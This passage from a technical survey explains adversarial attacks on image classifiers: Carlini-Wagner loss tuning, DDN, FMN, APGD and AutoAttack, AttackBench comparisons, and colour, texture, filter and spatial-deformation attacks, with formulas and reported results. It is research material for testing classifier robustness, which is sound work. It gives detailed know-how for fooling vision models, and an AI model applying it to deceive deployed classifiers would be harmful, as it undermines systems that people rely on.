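where $t$ is the target class. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss $h$ is the amount by which the target trails the leading class. If the target for the cat photograph is fox, $h$ starts at 3. Once fox draws level with the leader, $h$ stays at zero and only the size of the perturbation is left to reduce. A positive $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target leads by that margin, which gives a more confident mistake.

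The constant $c$ sets the weight of $h$ relative to the squared distance. Suppose $h$ starts at 3 and falls by 1.5 for each unit of distance $d$ that the image moves in the best direction, so that it reaches zero at $d = 2$. Up to that point, the attack minimises $d^2 + c(3 - 1.5d)$. With $c = 1$, the minimum is at $d = 0.75$, where fox still trails by almost 1.9, so the attack fails. The minimum reaches $d = 2$ when $c$ is about 2.67 and stays there for any larger value.

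In this example a large $c$ does no harm, but real searches do not find exact minima. According to Carlini and Wagner, when $c$ is large, the first steps reduce the loss without regard to the size of the perturbation, and the search then ends at a poor solution. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations. They therefore look for the smallest $c$ with which the attack succeeds. In their tests of the seven losses, they used 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 steps of Adam (a standard optimiser for training neural networks), which takes up to 200,000 gradients per image.

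The choice of loss mattered more than the method of keeping pixel values valid. One of the seven losses had the same formula as $h$ but used softmax probabilities instead of logits. With random target classes on MNIST, attacks using it reached the target class in 44% of cases, while attacks using the logit version always did. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its perturbations were about 25% longer than those from the logit version.

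A confident model gives the target class a probability near zero, and small changes to the image hardly affect that probability. Starting the search then requires a very large $c$, the weight on the loss. For one probability-based loss, the average $c$ was about a million. As the image approaches the boundary, the gradient grows enormously, and with the same $c$ the loss outweighs the term that keeps the perturbation small. Logits change almost linearly as the image moves toward the boundary, so one value of $c$ can suit the whole search.

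To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack optimises a new variable $w$ and sets each pixel to $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$. This expression always lies in that range, so the optimiser doesn't need clipping. However, image files store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding to these values can undo a very small perturbation. If it does, a further search changes one pixel value at a time until the attack works again.

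The L0 and L-infinity versions of the attack need different procedures from the L2 version. The L0 norm has no useful gradient, so the attack runs the L2 version, finds the pixel whose change contributes least, restores it to its original value and excludes it from later rounds. It repeats this until the L2 version can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so penalising it reduces that change while another grows to replace it. The attack instead penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% after each round in which all changes stay below it.

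Carlini and Wagner reported a 100% success rate on all three datasets they tested. On ImageNet, their untargeted attack produced perturbations with an average L2 norm of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. Part of this advantage came from using more computation to run the attack against many target classes and keep the closest result. They reported that their L2 attack was 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks.

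### Replacing the penalty with an adjustable budget

The search for $c$ takes a lot of computation because no single value suits all images. Rony and colleagues found that the best values on MNIST ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no penalty. It takes a gradient step, then rescales the perturbation to a set length. If the current image fools the model, the attack shortens this length by a small percentage. Otherwise, it lengthens it by the same percentage.

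If the percentage is 5, one increase and one decrease multiply the perturbation's length by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so it keeps shrinking slightly even as the image moves back and forth across the boundary. DDN uses cross-entropy, but it divides the gradient by its own length before each step, so the gradient's growth by orders of magnitude during the search does not affect the step size. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took less than 10 minutes, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took more than 35 hours. DDN also performed better in the untargeted case.

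DDN works only for the L2 norm. Pintor and colleagues' Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) extends the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity. Its main change is to shorten perturbations that exceed the set length without stretching those that fall below it. DDN does both, and the stretching makes it hard to explore sparse perturbations. For the L0 norm, FMN shortens a perturbation by keeping the largest changes and setting the rest to zero. FMN also replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits, shrinks its steps over time, and sets its first budgets with the same linear estimate of the distance to the boundary that DeepFool uses.

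Later work treats the loss, the step-size schedule and the update rule as interchangeable parts of an attack. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) presents FMN as an algorithm that takes all three as inputs, and *HO-FMN* (2024) continues this line of work.

The attack in *σ-zero* (2024) changes how the search handles the L0 norm. Counting changed values gives no gradient, because a change of 0.001 and a change of 0.5 both count as one. σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth approximation. For example, $\delta^2 / (\delta^2 + \sigma)$, with a small $\sigma$, is zero for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a clearly changed one, with a slope in between that a gradient search can follow. As it runs, σ-zero also adjusts the balance between lowering the loss and keeping the perturbation sparse.

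### A step size that adapts

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes many of the failures of PGD, a fixed-budget attack, to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step size, the loss soon stops rising, so more iterations add little, and the best step size differs between models. The paper proposes replacing PGD with Auto-PGD (APGD), in which the attacker chooses only the number of iterations.

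APGD starts with a step of twice the budget, enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The last check left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best image found so far. It explores the permitted region with large steps early on, then refines the best result with smaller ones. Each update also includes momentum, a quarter of the previous movement, so a single misleading gradient has less influence.

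### The vanishing gradient of cross-entropy

A change to the model that affects none of its predictions can stop a cross-entropy attack. If a developer multiplies the model's logits by 1,000, those for the cat photograph become 3,000, 2,000 and 0. Their order is the same, so the model still predicts "cat". But the probabilities of dog and fox are now so small that a computer stores them as zero, and the gradient of cross-entropy becomes exactly zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it can work with a tiny gradient but has no direction in which to change the image when the gradient is zero.

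Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective. The network classified 81.3% of clean images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy reduced this only to 79.7%, while APGD with a different loss reduced it to 41.2%.

The difference of logits avoids this particular failure, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference, which gives the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

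$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 3, 2 and 0 and the first belongs to the correct class, the DLR is −1/3, and it stays the same when all three logits are multiplied by 1,000. If an attack changes the logits to 2, 2.5 and 0, the DLR rises to 0.2. A positive value means the model misclassifies the input.

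Croce and Hein tested the losses and the step-size rule separately on 43 models, so their effects can be compared. The table gives the models' average accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The PGD row shows results for the most successful version they tried, which also used momentum.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Difference of logits | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed step | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
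| APGD, adaptive step | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with either the plain logit difference or the DLR loss lowered accuracy by more than 4 points. Using an adaptive step size lowered it by 1 to 2 points. The two logit losses performed similarly on average, but on individual models the plain difference was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

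### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, the ensemble that Croce and Hein built around APGD, runs four attacks on each image:

- APGD with cross-entropy.
- APGD with a targeted version of DLR, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- A targeted version of FAB, a minimum-norm attack that moves along the decision boundary, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

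AutoAttack counts an image as a failure of the model if any of its four attacks succeeds. It is not purely gradient-based, because it deliberately includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients and can succeed where a model's gradients are useless.

Using nine target classes in APGD serves the same purpose as random restarts in PGD, and usually works better. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, APGD with nine targets left lower accuracy than the untargeted version with five restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons. On one model, it left 35.9% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for the untargeted version. Random starts may all lead to the same wrong class, whereas changing the target directs the attack toward a different one. On most of the MNIST models, the untargeted version left lower accuracy.

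Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defences, with the same settings throughout. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in 8. For the remaining model, it was within 0.03 points of the reported figure. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues dropped only from 47.0% to 44.0%, so the earlier PGD estimate for that network had been fairly accurate.

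One defence, with a reported accuracy of 52.4%, shows why the attacks need to differ. FAB failed on every image that the model classified correctly. The two versions of APGD reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%. Across the 49 models, targeted APGD with DLR was the most reliable single attack, never more than 12 points behind the best, while APGD with cross-entropy was as much as 89 points behind. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

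### Comparing attacks on equal terms

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but they use different models, settings and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 gradient-based attacks under common conditions. It tested 102 implementations, which were all the versions the team could find in six software libraries and in the original authors' code. The targets were five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, including one undefended model for each dataset. The paper reports 815 experiments, but the runs it itemises, 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, add up to 650.

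Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. A minimum-norm attack could use them all in one run of 1,000 steps. To make the two kinds comparable, a fixed-budget attack had to divide its passes among ten runs that searched for the smallest perturbation budget that worked, first by doubling or halving the budget and then by narrowing the range.

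To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues plot the model's accuracy against the budget, from zero to $\varepsilon_0$. A stronger attack brings accuracy down sooner, so the area under its curve, $A$, is smaller. They compare this area with $A^*$, the area for an imaginary best attack that uses the smallest perturbation any of the tested attacks found for each image. The limit $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero. If $\rho$ is the accuracy on clean images, the optimality score is

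$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and the smallest known perturbations have norms of 1, 2 and 4. An attack finds perturbations with norms of 1, 3 and 4. Then $\varepsilon_0 = 4$, $A^* = 7/3$ and $A = 8/3$, so the score is 80%. A score of 100% means that no tested attack did better on any image, though smaller perturbations may still exist. The overall score for a dataset is the average of the attack's scores over the dataset's models.

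| Norm | Leader on CIFAR-10 | Runner-up on CIFAR-10 | Leader on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero (98.4%) | FMN (85.3%) | σ-zero |
| L1 | PDPGD (93.2%) | APGD (90.9%) | APGD |
| L2 | DDN (92.9%) | APGD (92.9%) | DDN |
| L-infinity | Targeted APGD (97.6%) | APGD (97.5%) | Targeted APGD |

PDPGD, short for primal-dual proximal gradient descent, is a minimum-norm attack from 2021. If the versions of APGD count as one attack, four attacks hold all eight first places. APGD does well under three norms even though it was designed for a fixed budget, so an attack's goal matters less when the attacker can search over budgets. The choice of attack matters most for the L0 norm, where σ-zero leads by 13 points on CIFAR-10.

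AttackBench shares some authors with σ-zero, DDN and FMN, so they had a stake in the results. The benchmark ran all attacks automatically with default settings and its code is public, which limits the room for favouritism. PDPGD and APGD come from other groups.

### What the leading attacks share

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its raw size does not determine how far the image moves. None of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size. Adam and momentum appear only occasionally, so the choice of optimiser seems less important.

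These are correlations among attacks that differ in several ways at once. BIM and PGD use fixed step sizes but still reached the top five for the L-infinity norm on CIFAR-10, and BIM scored 94.6%. This fits the modest gain Croce and Hein measured when they changed only the step-size rule.

The older minimum-norm attacks did worse than their original results suggest. The weakest versions of DeepFool were among the five lowest-ranked attacks on CIFAR-10 for both L2 and L-infinity. The version in the Foolbox library fooled the models on 98.6% of images under the L2 norm but scored only 40.6%, because its perturbations were much larger than necessary. It scored 67.2% on the undefended model and 0.9% on a model whose defence obscures the gradients. DeepFool depends on a local linear estimate and stops as soon as the prediction changes, so it cannot correct a bad estimate.

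Carlini and Wagner's attack also had uneven results. Foolbox's L2 version scored 95.8% on the undefended CIFAR-10 model and 67.3% on the one with obscured gradients. Cinà and colleagues had to fit the whole search into 2,000 passes, which put the attack at a disadvantage because most implementations normally take 10,000 steps for each of several values of $c$.

### The same attack in different libraries

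An attack's score can depend as much on its implementation as on the attack itself. For the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to one default setting, the number of random starting points, which is five in the toolbox and one in the original. The extra runs used up the permitted passes before the search could reach smaller budgets. With unlimited computation, they might have helped.

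On ImageNet, the original version of APGD fell behind the version in another library, AdvLib, scoring 36.2% for L2 and 39.1% for L-infinity, compared with AdvLib's 95.9% and 97%. The most visible difference between them is that the original used cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib used DLR.

Other implementations waste computation or crash. Some versions of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack use two backward passes to compute the gradients of two logits separately, although one pass could compute the gradient of their difference. Foolbox's L0 version of FMN sometimes crashed while shortening the perturbation. Published results for "APGD" or "Carlini and Wagner" are therefore hard to compare unless each paper states the implementation, the loss and the number of passes.

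## Changing colour, texture, shape and viewpoint

A pixel attack such as PGD can raise one pixel value and lower its neighbour, so only a small budget stops the result from looking like noise. Content-based attacks tie the changes together. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, put the difference in one line each. A pixel attack adds a separate number to every value, while their colour attack applies a single function $f$ to every pixel:

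$$(x_1,\dots,x_n) \to (x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_n+\delta_n) \qquad\qquad (x_1,\dots,x_n) \to (f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

With the second kind of change, pixels that started out the same colour still match afterwards. Outlines and shading therefore tend to survive much larger changes than a pixel attack could make unnoticed. Other content-based attacks also change pixels together, by region, through a photo filter, or by moving them as a group.

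### One colour shift for the whole picture

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, started from a finding in psychology that people name objects by shape more than by colour. SemanticAdv, their two-number shift of hue and saturation, therefore changes colours and keeps shapes. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, which starts at 0 with red and passes through yellow, green and blue before it returns to red at 1. Saturation runs from 0 for grey to 1 for the most vivid colour. Since hue is circular and saturation is not, the attack wraps one and clips the other:

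$$H' = (H+\delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad S' = \operatorname{clip}(S+\delta_S,\, 0,\, 1), \qquad V' = V$$

The third component, value, is the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue levels. A hue shift of 0.5, half a turn of the wheel, changes an orange-brown pixel with levels of 200, 100 and 50 into a blue one with levels of 50, 150 and 200. The largest level is still 200, but red has fallen by 150 steps and blue has risen by 150, whereas Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of at most 8 steps on CIFAR-10.

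The attack makes up to 1,000 random tries, each with a hue shift drawn from anywhere on the colour wheel. The saturation shift starts at zero, and its permitted range grows by only a thousandth with each try, because a large shift makes the picture grey or garish. The attack stops at the first image the model misclassifies. On CIFAR-10, the first try fooled VGG16, a standard classifier, on more than 14% of images, and the full search cut its accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%.

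Adjusting only two numbers gives little control over which mistake the model makes. When Hosseini and Poovendran ran a targeted version of the attack, it succeeded in 35.4% of cases, so an average image could reach about three of the nine wrong classes. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* says that the attack does not scale to complex datasets. However, Shamsabadi and colleagues measured a 93% success rate on ResNet-50, a larger network, using photographs with many more classes. They criticised the attack for severely distorting colours. The method does not limit the hue, so the first try may well turn grass purple.

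The attack has several names. *SCOOTER* (2025), a study in which people judge adversarial images, calls it SemAdv and describes it as the first unrestricted attack based on colour. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) calls it SAE, which some charts shorten to SA. SemanticAdv, a similarly named 2020 attack by Haonan Qiu and colleagues, edits attributes of the image instead of shifting its colours.

### A separate shift for each region

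Changing a colour while keeping its value component fixed can still change how bright it looks. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same value, but yellow looks much lighter. ColorFool works in Lab, a colour space designed to match human perception more closely. Its L channel runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, $a$ from −128 for green to 127 for red, and $b$ from −128 for blue to 127 for yellow. The attack changes only $a$ and $b$.

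Shamsabadi and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. A segmentation network, trained on 150 kinds of region, divides the picture into regions.
2. The attack marks people, sky, vegetation and water as sensitive, because odd colours there would attract attention.
3. It draws one random shift in $a$ and one in $b$ for each region. People get no shift at all. Sky, water and vegetation get a shift from a limited range, and everything else gets one from the whole range.
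4. On try $n$ out of $N$, it multiplies the shifts by $n/N$, puts the regions back together and shows the picture to the model. If the model still gives its original label, the attack draws again.

The limited ranges depend on the colours already in the region. If the $b$ values in a patch of sky run from $l$ to $u$, the shift must lie between $-128-l$ and $-u$. After a full shift, the lowest value is at least −128 and the highest is at most 0, so the whole patch is on the blue side. The same rule for $a$ keeps the patch on the green side. Water follows the same rules as sky, while vegetation must be on the green side of $a$ and the yellow side of $b$.

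Suppose the $b$ values in a blue sky run from −40 to −15, so the permitted shifts are −88 to 15. If the attack draws −60 on try 100 of 1,000, the sky shifts by only a tenth of that, −6. At sunset, when the values might run from 5 to 30, the permitted shifts are −133 to −30, and a full shift would turn the sky blue. A tenth of that shift leaves much of the sky yellow, so early tries can fall outside the "natural" range. This probably does little harm, since the colours stay close to those in the photograph.

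ColorFool needs only the model's predicted label and works on images of any size. How natural its images look depends on the segmentation and on a short list of sensitive object types. Bananas and fire engines are not on the list, so they can take any colour. *Natural Color Fool* addresses this by replacing the unlimited colour shifts with colours drawn from a library of colour distributions. It also refines the result with the gradient of a surrogate model, whereas ColorFool relies on repeated random draws.

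### Fitting a colour function by gradient

ReColorAdv, Laidlaw and Feizi's own attack, uses gradients to search for the function $f$. It works in CIELUV, which like Lab separates lightness from colour and makes distances roughly match perceived differences. The attack stores a new colour for every point on a grid of 16 by 32 by 32 colours. For a colour between grid points, it takes a weighted average of the new colours at the eight surrounding points. Each of the 16,384 grid points has three numbers, so the attack adjusts 49,152 numbers in total.

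Two constraints keep $f$ reasonable. No grid colour may move by more than 6% of the scale in any dimension, which the attack enforces by clipping, as PGD does. Similar colours should also move in similar ways. If green gets lighter, so should yellow-green. This is hard to enforce exactly, so the attack adds a penalty to the loss, summed over neighbouring grid points $g$ and $g'$:

$$\sum_{g}\;\sum_{g' \in \mathcal{N}(g)} \big\lVert (f(g)-g) - (f(g')-g') \big\rVert_2$$

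The penalty matters most for small pictures. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, far fewer than the function's 49,152 settings. Without the penalty, the attack could change pixels with slightly different colours almost independently, much as a pixel attack does. The grid's resolution also matters, because with a finer grid for lightness the attack sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

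Laidlaw and Feizi used Carlini and Wagner's difference of logits as the loss and took 300 steps with the Adam optimiser. The attack cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%. In ordinary RGB, it cut accuracy to 5.9% and left bright green patches. SemanticAdv's hue-saturation-value space is poorly suited to gradient search because the derivative of the conversion from RGB has sudden jumps, so Laidlaw and Feizi had to replace the conversion with an approximation.

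An attacker can also combine a colour function with a pixel perturbation. Suppose two grey pixels have brightness 0.5 and 0.8, the function can darken or lighten both by the same percentage, up to 10%, and the perturbation can change each by up to 0.03. Darkening both pixels by 10% and then adding 0.03 to the first gives 0.48 and 0.72. The perturbation alone could not darken the second pixel by 0.08, and the function alone could not darken the first by 4% and the second by 10%. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that, for any greyscale picture that is not too dark, the combination can produce changes that neither method can produce alone.

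### A colour curve

ACE, short for Adversarial Color Enhancement, has far fewer settings. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, took the colour curve found in photo-editing software, which assigns a new brightness to each old one, and fitted it by gradient. The curve consists of $K$ straight pieces. A channel value $x$ between 0 and 1 that falls in piece $k$ becomes

$$F_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \theta_i + \big(Kx-(k-1)\big)\,\theta_k, \qquad \theta_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \theta_i = 1$$

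Each $\theta_i$ is the amount by which the curve rises over one piece. If there are four pieces and the curve rises by 0.25 over each, the picture does not change. If it rises by 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, a value of 0.125 becomes 0.2 and a value of 0.5 becomes 0.6, while black and full brightness do not change. Since no $\theta_i$ is negative, the curve never falls, so a value that was higher than another in the same channel cannot become lower than it.

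The attack minimises Carlini and Wagner's logit loss plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_i(\theta_i - 1/K)^2$, which pulls the curve towards the one that leaves colours unchanged. Without the penalty, the colours became unrealistic. Zhao and colleagues chose a curve with 64 pieces and set $\lambda = 5$.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the same filter with a random search in place of the gradient, which isolates the effect of the search method. The gradient version had the higher success rate, even with far fewer iterations. Dividing the curve into more pieces improved the gradient version, because it allows finer adjustments, but made the random search steadily worse. They attribute the decline to the search space growing exponentially. The geometry of the curve may also contribute. If a random search draws the pieces independently and rescales them to add up to 1, their ups and downs average out,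 so most random curves with many pieces hardly alter the picture. Such a curve typically moves a mid-grey value by about 40 brightness steps with 4 pieces, but by only about 9 with 64.

*Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) revised the attack and renamed it AdvCF. AdvCF drops the penalty and runs PGD on the curve's parameters, with a hard limit on each. In the main experiments, the curve's steepest piece could be at most 16 times as steep as its flattest. Random search was much weaker than AdvCF, even with ten times as many tries.

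The same paper compares AdvCF with other colour attacks on Inception-v3. After 100 gradient steps, AdvCF fooled the network on 88.7% of images, ReColorAdv on 90.0%, and cAdv, which recolours pictures with a neural network, on 93.0%. ColorFool reached 60.2% with 500 random tries and took 40 seconds per image, compared with 12 to 15 seconds for the others. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to ColorFool, which does not use the available gradients. They had also tuned the attacks to fool other models about equally often. The test with one filter and two search methods is therefore better evidence that gradients help.

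One variant of AdvCF also makes the curve imitate a style, by penalising the adversarial image's distance from a version of the photograph with an Instagram filter applied. On their own, the Nashville and Toaster filters lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8%, respectively. When AdvCF imitated them, accuracy fell to 8.7% and 8.5%, so almost all of the drop came from the optimisation rather than the style.

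Gradient search can also take account of what the picture shows. Another variant of ACE fits a separate curve to each region, with a strict penalty for a cat and a loose one for the blanket under it, since blankets come in many colours. *ALA* (2022) applies gradient search to lightness and argues that this is more efficient than random search.

### Recolouring with a neural network

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Anand Bhattad and colleagues introduced two attacks, cAdv for colour and tAdv for texture. cAdv discards a picture's colours and generates new ones with a colourisation network, which is normally used to colour black-and-white photographs. The network takes the lightness of each pixel, colour hints from a user, and a mask that marks where the hints apply. cAdv keeps the lightness and the network's weights fixed. It passes the gradient of the classifier's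 loss back through the network and adjusts the hints and the mask until the classifier gives the target label.

The attack relies on the network to keep the picture natural. The network has learned from real photographs that colours follow the boundaries of objects and vary smoothly inside them, so it tends to produce a plausible picture even from adversarial hints. Bhattad and colleagues first tried changing the network's weights as well, which was the easiest version to optimise but destroyed what the network had learned. In one result, a grey road turned blue and the classifier labelled the picture a tench (a fish), although the car on the road was still obvious. The main experiments on cAdv used hints and masks, but Shamsabadi and colleagues describe the earlier version in their ColorFool paper, under the name BigAdv.

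cAdv also needs to know which colours it can safely change. It sorts the pixels into eight groups by colour and asks the network how sure it is of each pixel's colour. The network is sure that a road is grey and unsure about an umbrella. The attack then takes 50 hints from the original photograph, all from the four groups with the most certain colours. These hold the road near grey and leave the umbrella free. ColorFool makes a similar distinction with a fixed list of four categories, whereas cAdv gets it from the statistics of photographs. Using 500 hints made the pictures worse, because the search had to match so many original colours and reach the target label at once.

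cAdv succeeded on 99.8% of images in targeted attacks on ResNet-50. Its hints and mask together have three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 for a 224 by 224 picture, which is as many as a pixel attack can change. An attack can keep a picture natural by changing only a few settings, or by using a network that produces natural pictures from almost any settings.

### Texture and style

tAdv copies texture from another picture. It needs a measure of texture that ignores where things are, and it gets one from VGG19, a pretrained classifier. Each channel in a layer of the network responds to some pattern, such as stripes or a patch of yellow. For every pair of channels, the attack multiplies their responses at each position and adds up the products. The resulting table of numbers, a Gram matrix, records that stripes and yellow occur together but not where. Bhattad and colleagues paired channels from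 adjacent layers, which gave more natural pictures than pairing channels within a layer.

The attack minimises

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{texture}}(x', x_{\text{source}}) + \beta\, L\big(f(x'), y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

where the texture loss compares the Gram matrices of the altered picture and the source. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 250 and $\beta$ was 0.001, so most of the gradient came from the texture. A random source picture works, but the change is easy to see. The best source was a picture from the target class whose features were close to those of the original, since it required less change.

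This loss has no term that keeps the image close to the original. If the search runs too long, the photograph starts to look like a painting, so tAdv stops after 14 steps of L-BFGS. It made ResNet-50 assign the target label to 98.0% of images. Larger texture weights raised the success rate and made the change more visible.

tAdv follows a gradient, and it adjusts the pixels individually. The only differences from a pixel attack are the texture loss and the absence of a norm budget. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes a case on the other side of this border, a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that replaces the L2 norm with CIEDE2000, a formula for the colour differences that people perceive. It measures the change as a person would see it, yet still alters pixels one by one. Whether an attack is content-based can therefore depend on its loss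 as well as on the transformation.

Style attacks are easier to classify, because their settings are properties of the whole picture. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) uses an encoder to convert a picture into channels of features and a decoder to convert them back. The mean and standard deviation of each channel describe the style. The attack multiplies them by factors between, for example, a half and two, and a penalty discourages changes to the content. It finds the factors by taking sign steps on their logarithms and clipping them, which is an ordinary L-infinity attack applied to those logarithms instead of pixel values.

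### Imitating a photo filter

EdgeFool amplifies fine detail, so the photograph looks sharpened. It splits the picture into a smooth part, with large areas and strong edges, and a remainder that contains the detail. It then amplifies the detail in the lightness channel ($L$) of the Lab colour space and keeps the original colour channels ($a$ and $b$). With the published settings, a faint detail of 2 units of lightness grows to about 7.4.

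EdgeFool makes the sharpened picture adversarial by adjusting how it splits the image. A small network produces the smooth part, and Shamsabadi and colleagues train it on two losses. The first is the squared difference from the output of a conventional smoothing filter, multiplied by 10. The second is the logit of the original class minus the highest other logit. Training continues until the picture fools the classifier and the first loss is below 0.0005. The attack searches over the small network's weights, which number roughly 32,000 based on its published dimensions. The classifier's weights stay fixed, as in a pixel attack, but its gradient continues back through the sharpened picture into the small network.

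FilterFool extends the method to other filters: gamma correction and log transformation, which change the tones of a picture, and two kinds of detail enhancement. Its network outputs the change to the picture, and one loss compares this with the change the real filter would make, using squared error and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity.

The adversarial loss is also new. Kurakin and colleagues aimed for the least likely class to avoid uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one dog breed with another. Shamsabadi and colleagues instead sort ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups, such as dogs (130 labels), birds, vehicles and clothing, and their loss pushes the prediction out of the original group and into whichever other group is easiest to reach.

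An attacker can also make plausible changes to an image's blur. In a photograph with a shallow depth of field, objects away from the plane of focus appear blurred, an effect called bokeh. *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to render this blur from a sharp picture and a depth map, which records distances in the scene. The attack keeps the network fixed and optimises the depth map to fool the classifier, which slightly changes how the background is blurred.

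### Moving pixels

An attacker can also keep the colours and move them. Give the pixel at position $(i,j)$ a displacement $(u_{ij}, v_{ij})$, and let it take its colour from that far away in the original:

$$x'(i,j) = x(i+u_{ij},\; j+v_{ij})$$

The source point usually falls between pixels, so the attack averages the four pixels around it, giving more weight to the nearer ones. A row of pixels with values 10, 10, 200 and 200 contains a sharp edge. If the third pixel takes its value from half a pixel to the left, it becomes 105, a change of 95 brightness steps, although the edge has moved by only half a pixel. In a flat region, the same displacement would change nothing.

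The averaging also makes the deformation differentiable. At the edge in this example, the new value changes by 190 for each pixel of displacement, and the chain rule multiplies this slope by the input gradient. A 224 by 224 picture has 100,352 displacement values, two per pixel, which is too many to choose by guessing.

Chaowei Xiao and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2018 as spatially transformed adversarial examples, or StAdv. Their method minimises a logit loss plus a penalty on the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels. The penalty depends on how unevenly the pixels move, not how far, so it is zero when the whole picture shifts sideways but high when one pixel moves alone. Laidlaw and Feizi point out that ReColorAdv has a similar penalty for neighbouring colours.

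Rima Alaifari, Giovanni Alberti and Tandri Gauksson introduced ADef in the same year. Its method resembles DeepFool's, so it has no penalty to balance, unlike StAdv and Carlini and Wagner's attack. At each step, ADef approximates the classifier as a linear function of the displacements and finds a small deformation that would change the label under that approximation. It smooths the deformation, applies it and repeats until the label actually changes. ADef measures a deformation by the largest distance that any pixel moves.

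ReColorAdv reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 3.0%, StAdv to 0.9%, and a pixel attack with a budget of 8/255 to zero. Huang and colleagues remark that deformations look unnatural in pictures with straight edges, where even a slight wobble is noticeable.

### Rotation, translation and viewpoint

Rotating and shifting a picture is a deformation with only three settings, an angle $\varphi$ and two distances:

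$$\begin{pmatrix} i' \\ j' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} i \\ j \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \Delta i \\ \Delta j \end{pmatrix}$$

Here the positions are relative to the centre of the picture. A rotation by 10 degrees moves a pixel that is 100 pixels from the centre by about 17 pixels, far more than StAdv or ADef would normally move it. The picture keeps its shape because everything turns together. The attacker only has to limit the angle and the two shift distances, and these three numbers are few enough to search on a grid, whether or not a gradient is available. Hosseini and Poovendran object that rotated pictures may look unnatural because rotation tilts objects and leaves black borders.

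Rotating a flat picture changes the viewpoint only in a limited way, since it cannot show the side of a car that the camera missed. To show that side, the attacker needs a three-dimensional model of the scene and a renderer. Laidlaw and Feizi cite work by Xiaohui Zeng and colleagues in which the attack changes properties of the renderer instead of the finished image.

### The attacks side by side

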